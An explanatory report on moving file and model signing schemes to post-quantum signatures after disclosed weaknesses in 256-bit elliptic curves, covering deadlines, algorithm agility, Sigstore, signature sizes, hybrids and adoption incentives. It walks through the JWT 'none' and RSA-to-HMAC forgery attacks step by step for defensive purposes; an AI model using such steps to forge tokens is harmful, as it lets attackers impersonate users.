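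Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the British government's National Cyber Security Centre, similarly told journalists that the discovery concerned algorithms now in use but was no immediate threat (Martin, 2026, *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate*).

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch cannot remove them. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Anthropic had published research on lattices, the mathematics behind ML-DSA, a few days earlier, but that research is unrelated to these weaknesses.

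Neither the companies nor the governments have named the algorithms, and a short statement from NIST (2026) doesn't name them either. The companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Nobody has published what an attack would cost, which is the figure a planner needs most. More details may be slow to appear. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the NSA has stopped the companies' AI research on cryptography and wants a "first look" at any future findings.

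Outsiders have tried to work out the rest from the NSA's technical advice. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. ECDSA and EdDSA, which NIST approves for signatures alongside RSA, both commonly use curves of this size, of which P-256 is the best known. The NSA asked operators to look in particular for EdDSA and for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, but did not mention short RSA keys. Since no quantum breakthrough accompanied the warning, Valsorda infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers.

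Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less convinced. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the same list could have appeared without any new attack. But that earlier guidance doesn't explain why the NSA allows 2,048-bit RSA for some older systems and makes no such exception for P-256. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, finds this odd because NIST rates P-256 as about equal to 3,072-bit RSA. Garrett also offers the innocent explanation that some old equipment may support nothing better than 2,048-bit RSA, whereas software that can handle P-256 can usually handle P-384 too.

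Google's response is stronger evidence. On 3 December it announced that from 15 March 2027 its Chrome browser would stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys but would still accept their 2,048-bit RSA keys (*Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, 2026). Google gave no reason for singling out P-256, but the choice would make little sense if P-256 were still the stronger of the two.

The evidence on RSA conflicts. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, says his company received a briefing, and that he advises people to assume both RSA and elliptic curves are at risk. According to the news site Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break 2,048-bit RSA. Prince may simply be being cautious.

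The weaknesses probably affect 256-bit elliptic curves, but a "broken" curve could be cheap or very expensive to attack. Garrett gives the example of the security chips that hold many devices' private keys. Stealing a key from such a chip costs perhaps tens of thousands of dollars. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, a P-256 key in the chip is still safer than a stronger key on a disk. But a certificate authority's key can be worth millions to an attacker, so the same price would offer little protection. Z therefore arrives earlier for the most valuable keys.

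A planner who cannot name a date for Z can still use odds. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a practical attack becomes available. The chance that it arrives during a migration of Y years is

1 − 0.95^Y

which is 14% for a three-year migration and 39% for one of nine and a half years. Waiting a year before starting the longer one raises the risk to 42%. The 5% is only an assumption, and after this month's disclosures it looks low for P-256.

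### The deadlines and whom they bind

President Trump signed an executive order on post-quantum migration on 22 June 2026. Two days later, OMB's memorandum M-26-15 set a schedule for federal agencies. Agencies must move their most important and vulnerable systems to post-quantum key exchange between 2028 and 2030, move those systems to post-quantum signatures in 2031, and finish the remaining systems by 2035. The often-quoted 2030 deadline, which Otto gives for the whole federal migration, therefore does not cover signatures. The memorandum excludes national security systems, meaning classified networks and certain military and intelligence systems.

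US national security systems follow CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of approved algorithms. From 1 January 2027, newly purchased systems must support these algorithms unless the purchase documents note an exception.

| Who must act | Date | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate authorities that Chrome trusts | 15 March 2027 | no P-256 keys in the chain above a website's certificate |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | first half of 2027 | their own systems migrated, critical ones earlier |
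| Google and Cloudflare | 2029 | their own systems migrated |
| Suppliers of national security systems | 2030 | only CNSA 2.0 signatures on software and firmware |
| Federal contractors | end of 2030 | compliance with NIST's post-quantum standards (rule not yet in force) |
| Federal agencies | end of 2030 | post-quantum key exchange on priority systems |
| Federal agencies | 2031 | post-quantum signatures on priority systems |
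| Owners of national security systems | 2033 | older equipment updated or replaced |
| Federal agencies | 2035 | all remaining systems |

The June order directs regulators to propose the contractor rule, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*. The companies' dates for their own systems are promises they can change. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies back a faster migration but set no common date.

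None of these deadlines directly binds a private consortium that signs models or photographs. They may still affect it through its customers, since a federal agency that must use post-quantum signatures will want products that support them. According to Soghoian, NIST also plans to publish a faster timetable for withdrawing the old algorithms. Agencies may miss their dates, as they did with SHA-256. Geller (2026) reports in *US government lagging in transition to post-quantum encryption, GAO finds* that in October the government's auditors found the migration lagging.

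Chrome's deadline is the most likely to hold, even though it gives only 102 days' notice. About a quarter of unexpired web certificates come from authorities with P-256 keys, but nearly all of those certificates will expire before the deadline, according to Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*. The authorities can replace their keys with P-384 or RSA, which browsers can already check. Chrome has therefore skipped the slowest stages of a migration, but P-384 and RSA will also have to be replaced before quantum computers arrive.

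### Whether signatures should wait for key exchange

OMB schedules key exchange first and signatures a year later, which makes sense against quantum computers. Eavesdroppers can already record encrypted traffic to decrypt later, whereas nobody can use a quantum computer to forge signatures until one exists. Post-quantum key exchange is also widely available, while post-quantum certificates are not. The schedule is sound only if no attack on signatures becomes practical before the end of 2031, or before 2035 for the less important systems.

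CNSA 2.0 reverses the order for software and firmware. Its deadline for signing them is among the earliest, because the key that checks a device's firmware is hard to change after the device leaves the factory. Web browsers and servers have until 2033. The early deadline for firmware is a better model for cameras and other devices that sign or check files, since their owners may keep them for ten years or more.

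An attack found by AI weakens the case for waiting further. Outsiders can roughly follow the progress of quantum computers, and a quantum attacker would need one of a few very expensive machines. Outsiders get no such warning of a mathematical discovery, and whoever makes it can keep it secret. If the attack runs on ordinary hardware, others can use it as soon as they rediscover it. Two companies did so independently within months, and there is no reason to think that only American laboratories can. Valsorda still puts key exchange first but no longer thinks work on post-quantum signatures can wait.

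A stopgap may also work against a mathematical attack. A quantum computer would threaten RSA and elliptic curves of every practical size, but a weakness in 256-bit curves might leave P-384 or longer RSA keys usable for some years. Signers who cannot yet use ML-DSA could move to one of these first, as Chrome is asking certificate authorities to do. The risk is that they will stay with the stopgap, as users of triple DES did.

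Organizations can start now without rushing. Soghoian fears a panicked upgrade that takes important systems down. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, calls the migration a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency, and the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends a measured approach for most users. They are mainly warning against hasty changes to working systems, whereas a file-signing consortium spends most of its first two years on specifications and software libraries. It can also begin collecting proof of date for existing files, which breaks nothing if Z turns out to be far away. New hardware is more urgent. Garrett notes that most security chips more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256, so a signer who buys another batch like them may have to replace every one.

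## Choosing algorithms and making them replaceable

A security chip that supports only RSA-2048 and P-256 cannot use a newer algorithm, and file formats and verification programs can have the same limitation. The remedy is cryptographic agility, the ability to change algorithms with little disruption and without redesigning the system. However, code that lets a verifier accept a new algorithm may also let an attacker choose an insecure one.

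### One algorithm, many, or a short list

The simplest design fixes one algorithm in each version of a format, so nobody can choose a weaker one. Version 1 might allow only P-256 with SHA-256, and changing either means publishing version 2. Russ Housley's *Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility* (RFC 7696, 2015), the IETF's general advice, grants that this saves designers from handling negotiation and administrators from choosing an algorithm. Housley's warning example is the first Wi-Fi standard, whose only encryption method, WEP, turned out to be very weak. Replacing it took an enormous effort, partly because the designers had built other details of the protocol around it. Barker and colleagues note that a new version number usually takes a standards body a lot of work, so they prefer formats that carry an algorithm identifier.

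The opposite approach is free negotiation, in which each party lists the signature algorithms, hash functions and key sizes it supports, and the two settle on a combination. Adding an algorithm is easy, but every program then has to work out which combinations are safe. Anyone who can tamper with the lists can mount a downgrade attack, so Barker and colleagues want the negotiation to have integrity protection at least as strong as any suite it might select. Housley adds that rarely used options tend to contain unnoticed bugs.

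A short registry of complete suites is a middle option between the two. One identifier fixes the signature algorithm, key size, hash function and everything else, and a policy determines which suites a verifier accepts. The registry can grow too long, however. The TLS registry had more than 300 suites by version 1.2, and version 1.3 started again with five, although it negotiates signature algorithms separately.

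For signed files, the short registry is the best choice because the signer and verifier have no live connection over which to negotiate. A signer needs only one suite, but a verifier needs every suite that any signer may use, so each added suite means more code in every verifier. Still, the registry should hold more than one suite, so that verifiers already have a successor installed when the first algorithm fails.

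Housley, like Barker and colleagues, recommends listing the required algorithms in a separate document, which a standards body can revise without changing the format. The standards body should also add new algorithms early. The secure email standard S/MIME introduced AES in 2004 and made it mandatory in 2010, which gave software makers six years to add it.

### What went wrong with JSON Web Tokens

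A JSON Web Token (JWT) is a small signed record that websites and other services use to remember who has logged in and what they may do. It has a header, a body and a signature, and the header names the signature algorithm. Many early software libraries checked the signature with whichever algorithm the header named.

The JWT standards include an algorithm called "none", for tokens that something else already protects. An attacker could take a valid token, change the user in the body to an administrator, write "none" in the header and delete the signature. A vulnerable library read "none" from the header, skipped the signature check and accepted the token.

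A second flaw affected servers that never meant to accept unsigned tokens. They expected RSA signatures, which they checked with a public key. JWT also supports HMAC, a method in which the same secret key both makes and checks the authentication code. The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker downloaded the server's RSA public key, which anyone may have.
2. They wrote a false token and changed the algorithm in its header from RSA to HMAC.
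3. They computed the HMAC code using the text of the public key as the secret.
4. The server read "HMAC" in the header and ran the HMAC check with the only key it had, the public key. The codes matched.

Neither attack relied on a weakness in RSA or HMAC. *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore*, by Trail of Bits, a security company that worked on Sigstore, traces both flaws to "in-band" signalling, in which the data specifies how it is protected. Because the attacker controls the data, they also control how it is checked.

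In practice, a file still has to carry an algorithm identifier, but the verifier should use it only as a label. The verifier should look up the signer's key, get that key's suite from the certificate or its own settings, confirm that the policy still allows that suite, and reject the file if the label differs. In the HMAC attack, a server that had recorded "RSA only" next to its key would have stopped at step 4.

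### How Sigstore gave up its single algorithm

Sigstore, the public signing service that model developers can use to sign their weights, originally avoided these problems by offering almost no choice of algorithm. Its developers hard-coded ECDSA with the P-256 curve and SHA-256 into nearly every component. According to Trail of Bits, they did so deliberately because flexible systems had a bad record.

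The decision became harder to defend as more organisations joined. Some had to follow rules that required other algorithms, and some wanted private installations that used only post-quantum signatures. Software can also stay in use for 20 years, longer than anyone can guarantee that P-256 will remain secure.

Trail of Bits and the Sigstore community changed Sigstore in three steps over about two years. They first wrote a central registry of suites, each pairing a signature algorithm with a hash function. The registry pairs P-384 with SHA-384, for example, so nobody can combine it with MD5. They then changed the two main services, the certificate authority Fulcio and the transparency log Rekor, so that their operators can choose which suites to accept. Finally, they let users of the signing tool Cosign choose a suite for signing files. To test this, they set up a private log that accepted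 only ECDSA with P-521 and RSA with 4,096-bit keys. It recorded a P-521 signature and rejected a P-256 one.

The timing looks fortunate after this month's disclosures, since the algorithm now under most suspicion is the one Sigstore had hard-coded everywhere. But the work dealt mainly with the keys of people who sign files. A user who switches to P-521 gains little if an attacker can forge the signature of a certificate authority that still uses P-256. Trail of Bits also wrote code for ML-DSA and for LMS, an older hash-based scheme, to show that the design could support them. Both still need to be added to the registry and supported by every verifier.

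Sigstore started with one algorithm and avoided the JWT flaws while its code was new, so its history does not show that the choice was a mistake. The hard part was finding the many places where SHA-256 had become an unstated assumption. A new scheme can launch with a single permitted suite and still include the identifier, the registry and the policy check from the start.

### Keeping the mechanism in working order

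If an identifier always has the same value, software that reads it may fail when the value changes. This happened with the introduction of TLS 1.3. A browser had always opened a connection by stating the highest version it supported, and a server that supported only older versions was supposed to reply with one of those. Some servers instead dropped the connection when they received an unfamiliar version number. Firewalls and filtering devices along the way caused further failures because their makers had assumed that every connection would look like TLS 1.2.

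Google enabled TLS 1.3 in Chrome early in 2017 and soon withdrew it, after filtering devices made by Blue Coat broke connections for users including a Maryland school district. Such devices affected only a small share of connections, but a browser maker can't accept even a small share of failures, because users blame the browser and switch to one that works.

The engineers responded by making the new version look like TLS 1.2. In the final standard, from August 2018, the browser puts the number for TLS 1.2 in the old version field and lists the versions it supports in a new extension. The two sides also exchange a session identifier and a dummy message so that the connection resembles a resumed TLS 1.2 session. This worked, but the old field can never again be used to negotiate the version.

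David Benjamin of Google devised GREASE to protect the remaining fields, and the IETF published it as RFC 8701 in 2020. It reserves a set of meaningless values, and a browser adds a few of them at random to its lists of supported algorithms and extensions. A server should ignore them, and one that doesn't will fail as soon as its maker tests it with a current browser, rather than years later when a real new value appears.

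Signed files can have the same problem. If every file carries the same suite identifier and a 64-byte signature for ten years, some programmer will reserve exactly 64 bytes for it. A consortium could publish test files with reserved identifiers and very long signatures, and approve only verifiers that can handle them. It could also let signers attach an extra signature block with a meaningless identifier. Verifiers should skip a block they don't understand but still require a valid signature under an accepted suite. Otherwise they could accept a file with no valid signature, as happened with "none".

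### The size of post-quantum signatures

The table gives sizes in bytes. The ML-DSA and SLH-DSA figures come from their NIST standards, and the FN-DSA figures come from Falcon, the design it is based on. The other figures are for the bare values, and certificate formats add a few bytes to these.

| Algorithm | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 (a form of EdDSA) | 32 | 64 |
| ECDSA P-256 | 64 | 64 |
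| RSA-2048 | 256 | 256 |
| FN-DSA-512 | 897 | 666 |
| FN-DSA-1024 | 1,793 | 1,280 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 |
| SLH-DSA-128f | 32 | 17,088 |
| SLH-DSA-256s | 64 | 29,792 |

In SLH-DSA, "s" stands for small and "f" for fast signing. FN-DSA is compact, but its signing procedure is hard to program safely.

These sizes hardly matter for large files. An ML-DSA-44 signature adds less than 0.1% to a three-megabyte photograph, and even an SLH-DSA signature is negligible beside the weights of a large model. Agents' requests have less room. Written as text in a request header, an ML-DSA-44 signature takes about 3,200 characters and an SLH-DSA-128s signature about 10,500, while common web servers by default refuse headers longer than about 8,000. Internet name (DNS) lookups have even less room. *Cloudflare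 Adds Post-Quantum DNSSEC to 1.1.1.1 Resolver* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that 2,420-byte signatures break assumptions about how DNS messages travel.

Large post-quantum signatures would affect the web most because one connection involves several signatures. Five ML-DSA-44 signatures and two public keys take up 14,724 bytes, compared with 448 for P-256. Tech Times' *Post-Quantum TLS Certificates* (2026) reports that a direct switch would add more than 10 kilobytes per connection and break about 5% of connections on real networks.

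Merkle Tree Certificates avoid most of this overhead. A certificate authority collects a large batch of certificates, say a million, and hashes each one. It then hashes the results in pairs and repeats this until one hash remains, the root of the tree. It signs only the root. Each website receives the 20 neighbouring hashes that link its certificate to the root, which take up 640 bytes.

Browsers download the signed roots in advance. When a browser connects to the site, it recomputes the path from the certificate to the root and checks that it already has that root. The connection needs one public key, one signature and the 640-byte proof, which total 4,372 bytes. The tree also serves as a public log, so the site doesn't have to send separate log receipts. A browser without a recent root needs a larger certificate that includes the signatures.

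Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit certificate authority, chose this method in June 2026, according to Tech Times. Cloudflare plans to issue such certificates from early 2027 (Zorz, 2026, *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*). It has applied to four of the programs that decide which authorities browsers and operating systems trust.

The saving depends on verifiers being online and regularly updated. Someone who opens a photograph in 2040 probably won't have the right root from 2027, so the file must carry the signed root as well as the proof. An image generator could still save time by signing one root for every thousand pictures, which would make a slow algorithm like SLH-DSA practical.

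### What the lattice papers weaken

The security of ML-DSA and FN-DSA depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. To save space, their designers used structured lattices, in which a few numbers determine many others. Cryptographers have long worried that an attacker could exploit this structure, and on 30 November 2026 Anthropic published papers describing a quantum algorithm that exploits it.

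CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from a group of outside cryptographers, gives its running time as roughly

n^(p(k) × log n)

Here n is the size of each structured block, k relates to the number of blocks, and p is a polynomial. For a fixed k, the formula grows much more slowly with n than cryptographers had expected. It omits smaller factors and applies to very large n, whereas ML-DSA always uses n = 256.

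The number of steps in the attack depends heavily on p(k). With n = 256 and logarithms to base 2, the expression equals 2^(64 × p(k)). If p(k) were 16, an attack would take 2^1024 steps, which is infeasible. If someone reduced p(k) to 2, it would take 2^128 steps, about the level of security that the smallest version of ML-DSA is meant to provide. These values of p(k) are only illustrations, but CIRG estimates that the real attack would need well over 2^1000 quantum operations against even that version, far more than known attacks need.

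The papers therefore don't break ML-DSA. They report no better attack on it with ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. But they weaken the argument that lattice structure is harmless. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon, and nobody knows whether these will reduce the computation needed for real key sizes. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an update in which Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, made the same point about k.

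Experts disagree more about what lesson to draw than about the mathematics. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises people who already use these algorithms to do nothing for now, because a hasty change is more likely to cause harm. NIST says it is still confident in its standards. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, asks why NIST accepted the risk of structured lattices when unstructured ones, which need larger keys, would have avoided it. But signers can't yet switch to a NIST standard based on unstructured lattices, because NIST has none for signatures.

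This was also the second such surprise in five months. In July, Anthropic researchers using Claude found an attack that halves the effective key size of HAWK, another lattice signature scheme (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). No real products were using HAWK, and its weakness doesn't carry over to ML-DSA. But the attack suggests that years without a published break are weaker evidence of security than they were before researchers began using AI to look for one.

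CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum algorithms, since a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves far more easily. It also recommends the highest security level that an application can support. This makes sense for ML-DSA because the higher levels add blocks, and the new attack works poorly against many blocks, though each signature grows by 2,207 bytes. FN-DSA reaches its higher level by doubling n, and the attack scales well with n, so FN-DSA's small signatures may be less of an advantage than they seem.

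SLH-DSA is the obvious insurance because its security depends only on hash functions, so neither the lattice papers nor the suspected weakness in P-256 affects it. LMS also depends only on hash functions and has smaller signatures, but the signer must keep a perfect record of which one-time keys it has used. Using a key twice can allow forgeries, and restoring an old backup could cause the signer to do so.

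A scheme can sign with ML-DSA day to day and still benefit from SLH-DSA if it requires every verifier to support SLH-DSA from the start and tests that support. If ML-DSA fails, signers and certificate authorities still need new keys, but the scheme avoids the one to five years that the worked estimate allows for updating verifiers. Relying on ML-DSA alone saves some code, but responding to a failure would then take at least as long as that update.

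### Whether to sign twice

A hybrid signature consists of two signatures on the same data, one older and one post-quantum, and the verifier must check both. An attacker has to forge both as well, so the cost of a forgery is at least

max(cost under the old algorithm, cost under the new one)

The verifier's rule for accepting signatures matters more than the number of signatures. If it accepts either of two signatures alone, forgery is only as hard as it is for the weaker one, because an attacker can remove the stronger signature and forge the other.

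The case for hybrid signatures is that nobody can be sure which algorithm will fail first. ML-DSA might suffer a mathematical break, or its relatively new software might contain a serious bug. Adding Ed25519 to ML-DSA-44 increases the combined size of key and signature by less than 3%. Bernstein (2026) estimates how many keys attackers could break and concludes that, even years after the first quantum attack, far fewer elliptic-curve keys than ML-DSA keys will be breakable.

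That estimate dates from June, before the suspicion about 256-bit curves arose. If those curves can be broken on ordinary computers, the Ed25519 half of a hybrid signature adds little security. P-384 or RSA with 3,072-bit keys would be a safer choice for that half, and neither adds much to the signature's size.

Opponents of hybrids point to their complexity. Barker and colleagues note that a hybrid requires more complicated protocols and certificates for two public keys, and that it may lead to a second migration when the older algorithm has to be removed. A certificate authority can put both keys in one certificate or run two separate chains with separate trust anchors. Separate chains take more work to check but are easier to phase out, since the authority can stop issuing certificates in the old chain.

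The second migration may come soon. NIST's final transition plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), came out in October and deprecates RSA and elliptic curves of every approved size after 2030. Ivezic (2026) reports in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that the plan also confirms a way to get hybrid key exchange certified for government use. Makers of hybrid signature products shouldn't assume that this route covers their products.

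Hybrids are also less necessary for signatures than for key exchange, because there is no recorded traffic to protect. This favours plain ML-DSA for agents' tokens if the operator can replace the algorithm within days. A camera or a trust anchor is harder to change, so the extra protection of a hybrid is worth having there.

For trust anchors, ML-DSA with SLH-DSA is probably the better pair. Neither has a scheduled end date, and they rest on different mathematics, as CIRG advises, but even their smallest versions together need about 10 kilobytes per signature. Barker and colleagues report that some standards bodies are already considering pairs of post-quantum algorithms.

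### Which formats can already name the new algorithms

A registry can list a suite only if the file format has an agreed identifier for it. RFC 9964 provides identifiers for the three sizes of ML-DSA in JOSE and COSE. JOSE is the family of standards that includes JWT, and COSE is its compact binary counterpart, which C2PA uses. Both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA have standard identifiers in certificates and in CMS, a format for signed messages and documents that S/MIME uses.

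For hybrids, the IETF has drafted "composite" signatures, which give a particular pair of algorithms, such as ML-DSA-65 with P-256, a single identifier. Software treats the pair as one algorithm, so it can't accept one signature without the other. The signer also adds a label for the pair to the data before signing, so that an attacker can't detach one signature and pass it off as an ordinary one. The drafts define many pairs, and a scheme should use only one or two.

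RFC 9964 also addresses the weakness behind the JWT attacks. Its new key format requires every public key to specify the one algorithm it is for. Older JWT keys could omit the algorithm, leaving the server to rely only on the token's header. With the new format, a verifier can read the algorithm from the key it already trusts and reject any token whose header specifies a different one.

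## Getting signers and verifiers to adopt the scheme

An agreed identifier for ML-DSA has no effect until signers use it and verifiers check the signatures. Most signers and verifiers are free to wait, which usually costs less than switching.

### Why the first adopters lose

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, treat a security protocol rather like a telephone network, whose value to each user grows with the number of other users. If A is the set of people who have adopted the protocol, person i joins when

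b_i(A) > c_i

where b is the benefit and c the cost. The first person to join pays the full cost and gets almost no benefit. Nobody joins, even if everyone would gain from moving together.

The share of users who must adopt a scheme before joining is worth the cost depends on how the benefit grows with adoption. Suppose universal adoption would give each user a benefit worth three times the cost of joining. If the benefit rises in proportion to the share of adopters, it covers the cost once a third of users have joined. Ozment and Schechter prefer a curve that rises steeply and then flattens, on which 9% is enough. Nobody can measure the curve in advance, so claims that a scheme is about to be widely adopted deserve some suspicion.

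As long as some honest senders don't sign their messages, a receiver cannot tell those messages from forgeries. Accepting unsigned messages loses most of the benefit of checking signatures, but rejecting them blocks every honest sender who hasn't adopted the scheme.

### When joining pays

Suppose a picture agency earns $400,000 a year from genuine photographs and loses $100,000 a year to forgeries, all of them unsigned. Checking signatures would cost it $20,000 a year. If photographers sign a share x of the genuine pictures and the agency refuses every unsigned one, its yearly profit changes by

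$100,000 − $20,000 − $400,000 × (1 − x)

| Share of genuine pictures signed | Change in the agency's yearly profit |
|---|---|
| 0% | −$320,000 |
| 50% | −$120,000 |
| 80% | 0 |
| 95% | +$60,000 |

Refusing pays only above 80%. Halving the cost of checking lowers that figure to just 77.5%, because nearly all the expense is lost business.

By contrast, if a photographer earns $50,000 a year from agencies and signing costs her $1,000, she gains by signing as soon as agencies providing more than 2% of her income refuse unsigned pictures. Almost any verifier that refuses unsigned work will therefore get signers to sign, but few verifiers can afford to be the first to refuse. The same calculation applies to a migration, where verifiers refuse work signed only with the old algorithm.

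The agency would do much better if it knew which photographers sign everything. It could refuse unsigned pictures in their names and accept all others, without losing any genuine ones. If forgers imitated all photographers equally, checking would be worthwhile above 20%. In practice, forgers would switch to imitating photographers who don't sign, which raises the threshold but also gives those photographers a reason to start signing. Ozment and Schechter hoped that DNSSEC, the system of signed internet names, would carry this kind of information for websites and email.

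Thaler and Aboba (2008), in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, reach similar conclusions from case studies. Protocols spread most easily when the people who do the work of adopting them also benefit, and when adopters gain something even if no one else has adopted yet. Network address translation, which lets several devices share one internet address, spread because it immediately helped whoever installed it. Free code also matters, often more than technical quality.

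*Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017), a later guide from the same internet standards community, recommends including six things in a transition plan: a survey of what people already use, an analysis of each party's incentives, phases with criteria for moving between them, a measure of progress, a fallback, and a way to reach the participants and hear their objections. Thaler warns that wishful thinking can distort the analysis of incentives. He also finds criteria, such as use of the old protocol falling below a set level, more useful than dates, because nobody can impose a date on parties who don't coordinate.

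Competitors are especially hard to persuade because each fears losing customers if it moves first. A neutral organisation can help by getting them to move together, as the Internet Society did in 2012 with a joint launch of IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system. Participants in a one-day trial the year before had planned to switch IPv6 off afterwards, but some found no problems and left it on.

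### Five campaigns

Ozment and Schechter list six ways to improve early adopters' position: a general mandate, a partial mandate, bundling the protocol with something people want, starting inside one large organisation, coordination, and subsidy. The five campaigns below used several of these methods. HTTPS encrypts web connections and uses certificates to prove sites' identities. Certificate Transparency records those certificates in public logs. STIR/SHAKEN signs the caller's number on American telephone calls.

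Italics mark commonly cited figures that a planner should check against the original reports. Each row measures something different, so the rows can't be compared.

| Campaign | Who could refuse | Who paid | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | browsers, which warned instead | sponsors, hosting companies | 30–45% of page visits in Chrome (2015) | 95–99% (about 2020) |
| Certificate Transparency | Chrome | certificate authorities, log operators, browser makers | 63% of HTTPS connections in Chrome (February 2018) | 99.5% of connections under the rule (week ending 2 September 2018) |
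| Email sender rules | Gmail and Yahoo | bulk senders | *27% of large email domains had a policy (2023)* | *48% (2025)* |
| STIR/SHAKEN | phone companies, within federal rules | phone companies | *almost no signed calls (2019)* | *about 40% of calls arrived signed (2024)* |
| DNSSEC discounts | lookup services, for badly signed names only | registries | *under 1% of Swedish and Dutch names (2010)* | *about half (2017), against 1% of .com* |

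### Free certificates and browser warnings

In 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 web certificates, compared with 40 million .com domain names. Visa and Mastercard required online shops to use HTTPS, but it did not spread far beyond shops and banks, partly because of the cost. In 2015 the five largest paid certificate authorities (CAs) charged an average of $178 a year for a basic certificate, according to *Let's Encrypt* by Aas, Barnes and colleagues. Installing a certificate often took an administrator more than an hour, and owners let about a fifth of certificates expire before renewing them.

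Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA, opened to the public in December 2015 and made certificates free and automatic. A program on the web server requests a certificate, and the CA replies with a value to publish at the site's address. The CA checks for the value there to confirm that the program controls the site, then issues the certificate. The program installs the certificate, which lasts 90 days, and renews it before it expires. Because no staff are involved in issuing certificates, the whole operation cost only about $3 million in 2018, which sponsors and donors covered. About 200 hosting companies built the process into their services, so many website owners got HTTPS without doing anything.

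Verifiers didn't have to change either. An established CA, IdenTrust, had signed Let's Encrypt's own certificate, so nearly every existing browser accepted the new certificates immediately. Aas and colleagues contrast this with DANE, a 2012 design for authenticating websites through DNSSEC. Servers gained nothing from DANE until browsers supported it, but browser makers had no reason to support it until servers used it, and no major browser ever did. A post-quantum migration is closer to DANE in this respect, because free certificates can get signers to switch but can't add ML-DSA support to old verifiers.

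Browser makers also pressured websites to adopt encryption. In 2017 Chrome began to label unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords, and in 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. Browsers bundled encryption with better performance by supporting HTTP/2, a faster version of the web's protocol, only over encrypted connections.

Growth in HTTPS use stalled around 2020, as Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) report in *HTTPS by default*. Much of the remaining unencrypted traffic goes to private addresses, such as a home router's, for which no CA can establish a unique owner. Some public sites had also never switched. Google tested a stronger warning on a small share of users and found that the typical user would see it less than once a week. In October 2026 Chrome began asking all users by default before opening an insecure public site, according to DeBlasio, Trouton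 and colleagues (2026) in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*. Users can still click through to the site.

It is hard to say how much of the growth was due to Let's Encrypt. Helme, in *The encrypted web is coming*, notes that the encrypted share of Firefox page loads rose by about one percentage point every four months before the launch and about one a month afterwards. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which helped to found Let's Encrypt, also credited faster servers, news about surveillance, and nudges from industry, governments and browsers for the growth in 2016.

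Figures for popular sites support these other causes. Thompson, Savage and colleagues (2018) found that most encrypted page views came from a minority of popular sites. Google's *Say “yes” to HTTPS* reports that the number of top-100 sites using HTTPS by default rose from 37 to 71 in a year. None of the top 100 used Let's Encrypt until about 2019, so its certificates cannot directly explain most of the rise in encrypted page views.

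Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures of mass surveillance better explain adoption by the large sites, which had the money to respond but needed time. Falling computing costs removed an obstacle that Ozment and Schechter still took seriously in 2006, but those costs had been falling for years and don't explain why adoption suddenly accelerated.

Let's Encrypt made its clearest difference to smaller sites. Aas and colleagues followed about 141,000 sites that stayed among the top million. The number without encryption fell from 62,142 in September 2015 to 20,362 in January 2019, while the number using Let's Encrypt rose from zero to 30,229. Some of the sites using Let's Encrypt had switched from other certificate authorities.

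A browser verifies a website's certificate every time it opens a new secure connection. But a basic certificate proves only control of a web address, and fraudsters can get one for their own sites as easily as anyone else.

### One browser's rule

Certificate Transparency began with no benefit for the CAs that had to do the work. Google supplied the incentive by making Chrome demand proof of logging in stages, which Stark, Sleevi and colleagues describe in *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?*:

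1. From early 2015, Chrome stopped showing the company's name beside the web address if an "extended validation" certificate, a more expensive kind, lacked log receipts.
2. In 2016 it began to block new unlogged certificates from Symantec, a CA that had issued certificates improperly.
3. From September 2017, websites could ask Chrome to insist on receipts for them.
4. From late July 2018, Chrome blocked any unlogged certificate from a public CA issued after 30 April 2018.

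Google announced the first rule in September 2013, but most CAs added receipts only in the month before the January 2015 deadline, and a few ignored the rule. In the following years, Verizon's CA issued more than 8,500 extended validation certificates without embedded receipts, so losing the company name evidently wasn't a strong enough penalty to make every CA comply.

The final rule broke few connections. In the week ending 2 September 2018, it covered 42.6% of HTTPS connections in Chrome, and 99.5% of those complied, so roughly one in 500 of all HTTPS connections in Chrome failed. Eight of the ten sites causing the most errors belonged to governments, and none of the ten supplied any receipts.

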